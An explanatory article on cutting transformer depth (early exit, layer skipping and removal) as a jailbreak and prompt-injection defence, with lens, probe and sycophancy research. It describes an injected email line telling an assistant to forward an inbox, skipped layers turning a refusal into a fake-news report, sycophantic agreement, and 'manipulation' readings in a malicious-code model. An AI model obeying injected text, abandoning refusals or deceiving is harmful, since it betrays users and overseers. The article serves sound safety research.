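# Running Fewer Layers as a Safety Measure in Transformer Models

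## What it means to run fewer layers, and why it might make a model safer

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates text by predicting one token at a time. For each prediction, it passes the tokens through a stack of layers. The layers have the same structure, but each normally has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The number of layers a token passes through is its depth. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and many open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have 32.

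Transformers ordinarily run every token through every layer. Engineers have several ways of running only some of the layers, together called "depth reduction", and nearly always use them to save time and money. Depth reduction later drew interest as a safety measure because, if the steps that make a model misbehave happen in the late layers, a model that never runs those steps might behave better.

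The misbehaviour discussed most often comes from jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection is text placed in the model's input, such as in a web page it has to summarise, and meant to override its existing instructions.

### How a token passes through the stack

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Every layer then adds something to each token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers affect one another.

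Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. It computes three smaller vectors from each token's vector, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. In "the capital of France is", information about France reaches the last word only through attention. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately.

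Write h(l) for a token's vector after l layers, with h(0) the vector at the start. Then

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)),

where f(h(l)) is the output of the next layer, attention and feed-forward network together. (Strictly, f also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, because attention uses them.) Apply this from bottom to top of a model with L layers and the final vector is a plain sum:

h(L) = h(0) + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of layer L.

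So a layer never replaces what came before it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) applies this to safety work, noting that a signal one component adds at some layer reaches all later layers, which can transform or amplify it. Later layers can also cancel the signal. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by adding the negative of what an earlier layer wrote.

After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the vector, and an output matrix converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

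The vector at any point in the model is called a hidden state. Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often compare positions by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

### The forms of depth reduction

Early exit stops at some layer E and applies the output step to h(E), so layers E+1 onwards never run. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) calls this sequence-level exit when the exit layer is the same for the whole text, and token-level exit when it can vary from token to token.

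Layer skipping leaves out some layers but still runs later ones. A token might go through layers 1 to 12 and then 17 to 32. A small trained component can select which layers to skip for each token, or a fixed rule can set them in advance.

Layer removal permanently deletes layers from the model. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, find the block of layers whose input and output vectors point in the most similar directions, delete it, and connect the layers on either side. They can then "heal" the model with a little further training.

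Running fewer loops applies only to recurrent-depth models, which pass the text through one block of layers several times. The operator sets the number of these passes, or loops, when the model runs. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model, so that it could use more computation on a problem without writing more text. The operator can also lower the number of loops to use less computation. Below, "dense model" means an ordinary transformer, whose layers each have their own weights and run once.

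Some safeguards run a classifier on the hidden states of early or middle layers, then halt and refuse if it detects a harmful request. This resembles early exit, but the model doesn't answer from a shallow layer. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a defence of this kind. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states, that run while the model writes and can stop it immediately. In both cases, a prompt that passes the check goes through all the layers as usual, so ordinary ability is at risk only when the classifier raises a false alarm. Reducing the model's depth is riskier because the shallower model has to produce the answer itself.

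### Why leaving layers out causes trouble

Training fits each layer to the vectors that the layer below it normally produces. Deleting layers gives the next surviving layer a vector unlike those it received in training. *Ghosted Layers* (Yun, Jo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference is exactly the sum of the missing layers' outputs. Llama 3.1 8B averages 67.8% on nine question-answering tests, but with 7 of its 32 layers removed it averages between 42.6% and 57.1%, depending on the rule for choosing which 7. Inserting a single matrix at the gap, fitted to estimate the missing sum, raised the lowest of those averages from 42.6% to 60.0%. A good part of the damage therefore came from giving the later layers the wrong input, rather than from losing something that only the deleted layers could compute.

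Removing layers can work because many of them change the vector very little. If h(l+1) is close to h(l), removing the layer between them barely changes the next layer's input. Gromov and colleagues expected the two vectors to be closer deep in the stack than near the bottom, where any error also has more layers left to spread through.

With early exit, the mismatch occurs at the output step instead. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) points out that the output step learns during training to interpret vectors only from the last layer.

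Exiting early also causes a problem for later tokens. Attention at each layer needs that layer's keys and values for every earlier token, which the model stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. If token 50 exits after layer 20 and token 51 runs through layer 32, token 51 needs keys and values for token 50 at layers 21 to 32 that the model never computed.

Shen and Zou sort the existing remedies into four kinds. The system can compute the missing keys and values later, which cancels much of the saving. It can prevent each token from exiting later than the one before it, so that no needed keys and values are missing. It can hide the incomplete token from the layers that lack its data, which noticeably lowers quality. Or it can copy the exit vector to each skipped layer and compute that layer's keys and values from the copy.

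Copying works surprisingly well if each skipped layer still computes its own keys and values. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) tested it on an eight-layer model that summarised news articles, letting each token exit at the first layer whose prediction matched the full model's. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, against 38.32 at full depth. When they instead copied the exit layer's keys and values directly, the score fell to 23.02.

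Recurrent-depth models can have the same gap. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that standard implementations store keys and values for each layer in each loop. A token that stopped after two loops therefore has no keys or values stored for the third.

Token-level exit complicates safety testing in two ways. A change in behaviour may come from the patched-up cache entries rather than from the loss of the late layers. Some tokens also still run to full depth, and the late layers can influence all later tokens through them. Stopping the whole text at one layer avoids both problems.

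### Methods built for speed

Researchers designed these methods to make models faster, not safer. Schuster and colleagues observed that some tokens are easy to predict and don't need every layer. Their system, CALM, stops running layers for a token once a confidence score passes a threshold, and it ran up to three times faster on summarisation, translation and question answering.

Elhoushi and colleagues found fewer unneeded layers in an ordinary model. On one coding prompt, tokens in a 32-layer Llama model needed 23.45 layers on average before the right prediction appeared, so even perfect exit decisions would have saved at most 26% of the computation. They therefore dropped layers at random during training (later ones more often) and scored the predictions of intermediate layers as well as the last. The resulting model can draft several tokens with its early layers, then use the remaining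 layers to check and correct them. This is faster but doesn't work as a safety measure, because the late layers still determine the final output.

*Balcony* (Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original model frozen and adds one trained layer at each exit, so that a single model can meet different limits on compute and delay. The added layers learn to reproduce the full model's output probabilities. An exit that does this well might also reproduce the full model's faults, and in jailbreak tests the benefit of exiting early has depended heavily on the underlying model.

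### Three conditions for a safety benefit

For depth reduction to make a model safer, three things have to be true of the same model at the same cut:

1. The processing that produces the harmful behaviour comes after the cut.
2. The processing that produces refusals comes before it.
3. Enough useful ability survives.

(For skipping and removal, read "inside the missing layers" for "after the cut" and "outside them" for "before it".)

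Suppose a 32-layer model works as an email assistant and exits after layer 20. Someone sends the user a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox. Suppose also that refusals are complete by layer 17, that the model can write a decent summary by layer 19, and that it switches from summarising the message to obeying it in layers 23 to 27. The assistant would then summarise the message, ignore the hidden line, and still refuse a request to write malware, as proponents of early exit hope.

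If the model instead switched to obedience in layers 11 to 14, exiting after layer 20 would be too late to prevent it. The operator could exit after layer 10, but the model would then produce neither refusals nor summaries.

Suppose instead that the switch stays where it was and refusals form in layers 22 to 25. The assistant now ignores the injection and helps with the malware. Its hidden state at layer 20 may even show plainly that the request is harmful, but the step from there to a refusal is missing. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which a probe at layer 16 had already marked a prompt as clearly harmful. With layer 21 running, the model began "I cannot provide a fake news report". With only that layer skipped while the model processed the prompt, it began "Here is a fake news report". Recurrent-depth models can also lose much of their refusal behaviour while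 they can still answer questions.

Finally, suppose refusals are back at layer 17, but the model can't follow anything but the simplest instructions before layer 29. The assistant can't act on the injection, but it can't do its job either. It would still get a perfect score on a test that only counted successful attacks.

The first and third conditions also conflict, to a degree that depends on the kind of harm. Obeying an injected instruction is arguably a separate operation from understanding the email that contains it, so a model could lose one without the other. The same applies to copying false examples from a prompt, where a middle layer may hold the right answer before later layers replace it. But the skill of writing malware is largely the skill of writing ordinary software, and any cut that preserves one will probably preserve the other. For harmful requests like that, safety depends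 almost entirely on whether the model still refuses after the cut. The exception would be a jailbreak that works by making late layers suppress a refusal that had already formed, since removing those layers could restore the refusal.

All of this assumes that each kind of processing happens in particular layers, which may not be true. Refusal could build up gradually over twenty layers, or settle at layer 15 for one prompt and layer 26 for another, and then no single cutoff layer would work for every prompt.

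### Measuring whether a shallower model is safer

Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer. An automatic judge usually decides whether an attack succeeded. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) records a success when the judge scores the answer above 0.5. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that the model actually helps with, whether or not they are written as attacks. False refusal means refusing a harmless request.

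None of these is enough by itself, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, therefore use the refusal gap:

refusal gap = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts.

If a model refuses all of 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, the gap between its refusal rates is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. If it refuses none, the gap is 0 − 0 = 0. The first model is useless and the second is dangerous, but they share the defect of treating the two kinds of prompt alike. The table compares them with Qwen3-1.7B, a real dense model that Azizi and colleagues ran with all of its layers and with a quarter of them.

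| Model | Refusal rate, harmful prompts | Refusal rate, harmless prompts | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, refuses everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented, refuses nothing and answers well | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all layers | 0.803 | 0.053 | +0.750 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, a quarter of its layers | 0.953 | 0.994 | −0.041 | 0.047 |

The quarter-depth model is the safer of the two real ones by harmful compliance alone, but its refusal gap has vanished and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 0.733 to zero. Azizi and colleagues say it neither refuses nor helps, so presumably many of its recorded "refusals" are failures to answer. A refusal gap near zero doesn't show which way a model has failed, so one also needs the two refusal rates behind it and a score on ordinary tasks at the same depth.

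Broken text can also distort the scores in the opposite direction. Shallow models tend to repeat themselves, and a judge may mark repetitive, on-topic rambling as harmful help even though it would help nobody. Azizi and colleagues dropped any answer in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences had already appeared, or in which more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. This filter is sensible, but it can leave very few answers to measure. For Qwen3-1.7B with three quarters of its layers, only 57 of 260 harmful answers and 18 of 200 harmless ones remained, so its refusal gap of +0.409 is weak evidence that refusal partly survived.

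## Reading the model's prediction at intermediate layers

Seeing what a model would output at each layer helps researchers judge where it could safely stop. The method that takes the least compute is to apply the output step directly to a token's vector from an intermediate layer. Researchers call this the logit lens, after logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Much of the early evidence that late layers can make a model's answers worse came from this method.

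### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The prediction at layer l is

p(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l))),

where h(l) is the token's vector after l layers, norm is the model's final normalisation step and W is its output matrix. With l = L, this is the model's ordinary prediction.

The final vector is h(l) plus whatever the later layers add, so the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. For a single token, this is the same calculation as early exit at layer l, so a lens reading on a question with a one-word answer is also a small early-exit experiment. For longer answers, a model that exits early at every token has to continue from text it produced that way, whereas a lens study usually reads the layers on text that a person or the full model wrote.

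The largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers. In the earliest layers, the top guesses nostalgebraist found were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of roughly the right kind. Better guesses followed, often long before the last layer. But when a text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 predicted the second "plasma" only in its very last layers, although it just had to copy the word. This single prompt was an early hint that copying from the context can happen in late layers.

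The lens is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then produce gibberish. This is less likely because each layer adds to the existing vector, so keeping the same coordinates is the easy default. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

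### The tuned lens

The logit lens fails on some models anyway. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction was often the input token. Even when the predictions are readable, the lens can favour some words regardless of the text. This bias was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

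Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a translator, which consists of a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l):

p(l) = softmax(W · norm(A(l)h(l) + b(l))).

Each translator's vector approximates what the later layers add on average, and its matrix converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train each translator to match the full model's prediction as closely as possible. Yun and colleagues used a similar approach when they fitted a single matrix to compensate for deleted layers.

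That training target makes it harder to choose where to cut the model, because a translator that learns to predict the full model's output may also learn to predict a harmful change that the late layers have not yet made. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) raises this concern, noting that a tuned lens would, if anything, be biased towards the final output. The choice of lens can also change the layer at which a computation seems to appear. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the plain lens had a decoding accuracy of about 5 to 8% in the middle layers, compared with 30 to 36% for a learned lens. In one worked example, the learned lens made a computation visible six layers earlier. An operator who used one lens to choose a cutoff could therefore misplace it by several layers.

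Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added line telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every answer option at every layer. They fitted two standard anomaly detectors to the records from normal prompts only, and tested whether the detectors could distinguish injected prompts from normal ones.

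The score was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one (0.5 is guessing). The better of the two detectors scored 1.00 on five datasets and between 0.64 and 0.81 on the other four. A simpler baseline, which measured only how far a prompt's middle-layer hidden state lay from those of normal prompts, did about as well. It scored 1.00 on six datasets, and the tuned lens clearly beat it on only one, by 0.81 to 0.57.

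The history of predictions across the layers was mostly unnecessary, because the middle layer's state already revealed the injection. The test used only one attack sentence, and it measured whether a prompt looks unusual, not the layer at which the model starts to follow it.

### Right answers that late layers replace

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) make the best-known case for stopping early. They studied few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples followed by a new item to solve. A prompt might give ten film reviews, each labelled "Positive" or "Negative", and then an eleventh without a label. Some prompts used what they call permuted labels, where every label was wrong in a consistent way, so that good reviews were always labelled "Negative" and bad ones "Positive". With three or more classes, every item of one class received the same wrong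 label.

The study covered 14 text-classification datasets, including sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase and news topics. It used 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of which were instruction-tuned. For each model and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts with up to 40 examples each. They measured calibrated accuracy, which corrects for a model's tendency to favour one label regardless of the input. In a two-class task, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median across the dataset.

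At full depth, GPT-J scored 65.5% when the examples had correct labels and 37.4% when the labels were permuted. It was copying the permuted labels rather than just getting confused. In tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label used for that class in the examples about twice as often after 40 examples as with none.

The logit lens then showed at which layers the damage occurred. In the early layers, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt. At what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. They locate this split at the layer where the gap in accuracy first reaches half its final size. It came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, between layers 13 and 17 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia 6.9B.

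With permuted labels, then, a middle layer gave better answers than the last one. Halawi and colleagues call this overthinking. (The word now more often refers to needlessly long written reasoning, as in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025).) For three of the models they report what happened on average when they set all the late layers' outputs to zero:

| Model | Layers kept | Permuted labels, all layers | Permuted labels, late layers zeroed | Correct labels, all layers | Correct labels, late layers zeroed |
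|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J gained 10.3 points on misleading prompts but lost only 1.5 on honest ones. GPT2-XL gained 2.7 points and GPT-NeoX gained 0.9. Each figure in the table has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the GPT-NeoX gain could easily be noise, and the GPT2-XL gain is not much larger than noise would produce.

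Even for GPT-J, running only the first 16 layers removes just part of the harm from permuted labels. They still lower its score by 16.3 points, compared with 28.1 at full depth, so stopping early removes about 42% of the drop.

The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. Llama 2 7B did better at layer 19 than at full depth on all 16 tasks, two of which were toy tasks. Each of the other ten models did better at the layer chosen for it on between 11 and 15 tasks. The chosen layers follow no obvious rule, so an operator would have to find the right one for each model. Pythia 6.9B, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B all have 32 layers, but their reported cutoffs are layers 5, 13 and 19, respectively. The effect also depends on how the prompt is worded. For one sentiment task, accuracy rose and then fell with ten of the 15 phrasings, but not with the other five.

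### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues also looked for the parts of the late layers that do the copying. The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Some heads, known as induction heads, continue repeated patterns. Given the sequence A B C A B, for example, an induction head attends back to the first A B and helps the model predict C (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

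Switching off only the late attention heads in GPT-J raised its accuracy with permuted labels to 47.6%, almost the same accuracy as when the late layers were zeroed entirely. Switching off only the late feed-forward networks raised it to 38.0%. The researchers therefore searched for what they call false induction heads. Suppose a prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and then asks about "beet". A false induction head attends from "beet" to the "sport" labels that follow the earlier vegetables, and makes the model more likely to answer "sport".

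They scored every head by how much attention it paid to labels following items of the same class, minus the average for labels following items of other classes. They then set the outputs of GPT-J's five top-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. This shrank the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, with little loss on correctly labelled prompts. Removing five random heads had almost no effect. The researchers had chosen the heads using only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, so the same heads evidently do this copying across different tasks. When half the examples had correct labels, the gap shrank by only about 15%.

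Removing five heads helped GPT-J nearly as much as removing twelve layers. The comparison is rough because the two percentages are averaged over datasets in different ways. Still, depth reduction seems imprecise even on the task that inspired it.

Either method can also remove useful behavior. Few-shot prompts are meant to make the model copy a rule from examples, and sometimes the user wants the odd-looking rule. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns that zeroing such heads may harm legitimate abilities, since related heads help with ciphers and base-8 addition.

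A further test by Halawi and colleagues suggests that middle layers have the same problem. When they replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", early exit on wrongly labelled prompts no longer beat chance. The middle layers had apparently relied more on the ordinary meaning of the label words than on the examples. A model that stopped there would resist mistaken labels, but it might also ignore labels that a user had deliberately redefined.

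The experiment also doesn't resemble most of the situations that worry safety researchers. Every answer is one label from a short list, so the results can't show whether a shallow model writes coherent paragraphs. None of the prompts calls for a refusal, and eight of the eleven models had no instruction tuning. The wrong labels imitate an honest user who makes consistent mistakes, rather than an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Halawi and colleagues ran a preliminary check on injected instructions, and GPT-NeoX did better at layer 20 than at full depth, but this check also used classification tasks.

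### Newer models and sycophancy

A similar pattern appears in more recent models. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in all six models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens favoured "dog" almost every time at layers 9 to 11 but never at layer 14.

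There are reasons to be cautious about calling this another case of overthinking. Accuracy here counts only items whose right answer is "dog". A lens biased towards "dog" at those layers would score close to 100% even if the model had not understood the prompt, and Belrose and colleagues found biases of this kind. Accuracy on the balanced control prompts also fell from nearly 100% to 49% in the upper layers, so the misleading labels were not the only cause of errors. Liu answers that any bias in the lens affects both kinds of prompt. That supports the comparison between them but doesn't show that the middle layers had worked out the answer. The errors were also harder to repair. When Liu zeroed the heads in Pythia 1B that most promoted the wrong label, the errors remained and accuracy on the control prompts dropped.

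Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, seems suited to the same treatment. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B") to multiple-choice exam questions. Seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lens showed no clear preference in layers 1 to 10. Its readings for prompts with and without the opinion began to differ around layers 16 to 19 of 32, and the user's answer was ahead from about layer 19.

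Wang and colleagues describe this as late layers overriding what the model has learned. Their curves fit that description poorly, because with the opinion present the model never strongly preferred the correct answer at any layer. If so, there was no correct answer at an earlier layer for an early exit to recover.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked at the same model more closely. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the user's opinion and incorrectly with it. The lens showed all four options staying near chance until layer 16. Then the correct answer rose sharply in prompts without the opinion, and the user's answer rose sharply in prompts with it.

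The lens alone suggests that the opinion takes effect at layer 17. Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token's hidden state with the state from the run without the opinion, one layer at a time. This began to restore the right answer from about layer 12. The opinion was already present in the hidden state several layers before the lens could detect it, in a form that didn't yet favour any particular answer.

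That ordering leaves no useful layer to stop at. Before about layer 12, the user's opinion hasn't affected the model's prediction, but the model has no answer yet. From layer 17 on, it has an answer that already matches the user's opinion. Removing a few of the early attention heads that carry the opinion worked much better than stopping early, eliminating most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of accuracy. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

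### Harmful content beneath a safe answer

The late layers make a good answer worse when the model is given false labels, but they can do the opposite when it is given a harmful request. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model with 40 layers. They reworded a standard set of harmful requests to make them less blatant and held out 100 for testing. At full depth, the model responded to 39% of the held-out requests, meaning it began to answer or said it was willing to.

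They then took an intermediate layer's state for the first token of the reply and passed it directly to the output step. The rate rose to 56%, counting every request that got a response at one or more of the tested layers after layer 13. The model therefore responded to some requests it would normally refuse when the late layers did not affect the first token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that safety training leaves harmful content in the earlier layers and adds safeguards in later ones.

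The headline figure overstates what would happen with a fixed exit layer. It combines results from 13 layers, so each request had 13 chances to succeed, compared with one at full depth. The highest success rate at any single layer was 40%, at layer 25, nearly the same as the full model's. Different requests got through at different layers, which led the researchers to describe the safeguards as specific to the attack. An operator who chose one exit layer might see the same overall rate of harmful responses as at full depth, but to different requests.

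The method also differs from early exit because only the first token came from the earlier layer. The full model generated the rest, starting from a token it might not have produced itself, so it is hard to tell how much of the harmful content was already in the middle layers and how much the later layers added once the reply had begun with something other than a refusal. The measurements were also fairly imprecise. About a tenth of the reworded requests had become harmless, and human raters agreed only modestly on which replies counted as responses (0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

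Still, the result weakens any general claim that models go wrong in their late layers, because some of this model's protection was also in those layers.

Evidence on deception comes from a newer lens. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* replaces the translator of the tuned lens with an average measured from the model itself. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in a token's vector would change the final vectors at that token and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J(l), and the reading is

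softmax(W · norm(J(l)h(l))).

J(l) also covers later tokens, so this Jacobian lens picks out words the model is disposed to output at some point, whether or not they come next.

In a model trained to write malicious code, the researchers read "secretly" and "trick" at intermediate layers. In safety tests, they found "leverage" and "manipulation" when the written output contained no such reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also flagged suspicious search results as a prompt injection in its middle layers. These results are encouraging for monitoring but less so for depth reduction, because a model can register harm in a middle layer and still not refuse, as in the *SafeDepth* example.

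The readings also suggest that a model may settle on its next word late, instead of drafting it early and refining it. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the readings from the middle layers included words such as "halfway" and "consciousness". They switched to the next word of the output only in the last few layers. Exiting at a middle layer could therefore produce words about the task instead of the next word of the output. The Jacobian lens is new, however, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result on that older model.

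### From a readable answer to a written one

All these lenses convert a hidden state into words, which can mislead in two ways. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that a word that ranks highest at layer 10 may drop out of the top words by the final layer, and that information the model depends on may never appear among them. The opinion signal in Llama is an example of the second problem. *Reading Between the Dots* adds that a lens can't detect anything the model computes in its attention patterns, or in directions of the hidden state that the output matrix ignores. If a lens shows nothing harmful at layer 15, that is therefore weak evidence that a harmful process hasn't begun by then.

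A model may be unable to give the right answer even when that answer can be found in a middle layer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families factual questions. For the questions the models got wrong, they applied a logit lens, a tuned lens and a trained classifier to the intermediate states. All three methods found the first token of the right answer in a substantial fraction of these cases.

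But the test for "found" was easier than what an early exit requires. The right token only had to score higher than at most eight other answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. For the logit lens, its best score from any layer between relative depths 0.4 and 0.9 counted. An early exit uses the prediction from a single layer, where the right token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary.

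Ruscio and Thompson also edited the final hidden state to strengthen the correct first token. In most of the models, this made that token the top prediction in the majority of failures, yet most of the full answers were still wrong. Similarly, a model stopped at layer 16 might not go on to refuse, even if a lens decodes "Sorry" at that layer.

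## Classifying hidden states, and refusing early

A model's hidden states could encode that a prompt is harmful without favouring any particular word, and a lens would then miss it. Safety researchers therefore usually look for this information with probes, which can also trigger an early refusal.

### Training a probe at each layer

To train probes, researchers collect prompts labelled harmful or harmless, run each one through the model, and save the last token's hidden state after every layer. They use the last token because attention has let it gather information from the whole prompt, and because the model computes the first word of its reply from it. They then fit a separate classifier for each layer. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

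score = w · h(l) + b

and labels the prompt harmful if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b to get as many labels right as possible, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The probe's accuracy on new prompts then indicates how easily a simple classifier can tell the two kinds of prompt apart at that layer.

Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024), in *EEG-Defender*, did this with 5,082 prompts that people had typed into an online demo of the chat model Vicuna, 384 of which were harmful. They trained probes on the harmless prompts and on the harmful ones that the model already refused (302 for Llama 2 7B chat and 140 for Vicuna 7B), then tested the probes on harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse. Up to layer 12 of 32, the probes caught more than 80% of these in both models. Probes on later layers did worse. However, the test prompts were apparently all harmful,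 so these figures don't measure false alarms, and a probe that labelled everything harmful would have scored 100%.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but doesn't prove that the model uses it. Probe training searches thousands of dimensions for any direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the model's later layers may not use that direction. The probe may also have learned some other feature that happens to differ between the two sets. If every harmless example is a maths problem, a probe can score perfectly by detecting maths.

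In the fake news example from *SafeDepth*, the model complied with a request that a probe had already flagged. Similarly, a probe that can flag harmful requests at layer 12 doesn't show that a model stopped at layer 12 would refuse them. To learn which layers refusal depends on, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its answers change.

### Where studies place harm recognition and refusal

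In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers, up to half the model, and gave the shortened model a plainly worded harmful request. When it complied, they recorded which layers were missing and stopped the search for that request. Across 100 requests and four models, the missing layers they recorded most often were early ones, and almost none of the later layers seemed to matter for refusal.

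In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead place the important layers in the middle. They first compared hidden states for pairs of prompts. The states for two harmless prompts stayed similar throughout the model, but those for a harmless and a harmful prompt began to diverge partway up. Baek's seminar slides on the paper explain how they then set the boundaries. They multiplied the weights of a candidate range of layers by a factor above one and counted how often the model refused harmless questions containing a dangerous-sounding verb, such as how to kill a computer process. Then they extended the range one layer at a time. If a new layer mattered for safety, these mistaken refusals increased, and if it didn't, the effect became weaker.

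Another approach is to look for the weights that safety training changed. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, and counted how many refusals this added. In both pairs of models they tested, one with 28 layers and one with 32, copying feed-forward weights added at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention weights. They then divided the feed-forward weights into four-layer blocks and added one block at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals most. In all six searches, the first block chosen covered the ninth to twelfth layers.

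*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad, ICML 2026) finds no special range of layers. Mohammad learned a harm direction for each layer and measured how far a prompt's last hidden state extended along it. This value rose steadily from the bottom of the model to the top for harmful prompts, but stayed flat or went up and down for harmless ones.

The table counts the first layer as layer 1. Some researchers count from zero, and mixing the two conventions would shift a relative depth by about 0.03 in a 32-layer model.

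| Study | Evidence | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, Li and colleagues | Refusal fails without them | Mistral 7B | 3–7 of 32 | 0.09–0.22 |
| | | Llama 2 7B | 5–7 of 32 | 0.16–0.22 |
| *Safety Layers* | Amplifying them increases mistaken refusals | Llama 3 8B | 6–12 of 32 | 0.19–0.38 |
| | | Llama 2 7B | 6–14 of 32 | 0.19–0.44 |
| | | Phi-3 mini | 11–15 of 32 | 0.34–0.47 |
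| | | Gemma 2B | 6–11 of 18 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Zong and colleagues | Their feed-forward weights transfer refusal best | Llama 3.1 8B | 9–12 of 32 | 0.28–0.38 |
| | | RealSafe-R1-7B | 9–12 of 28 | 0.32–0.43 |
| Mohammad | Harm signal in hidden states | Four model families | Rises throughout | No single range |

The "early" and "middle" layers are closer together than their names suggest, and in Llama 2 7B the two ranges share layers 6 and 7. Except for Gemma 2B, every range in the table lies in the lower half of the model.

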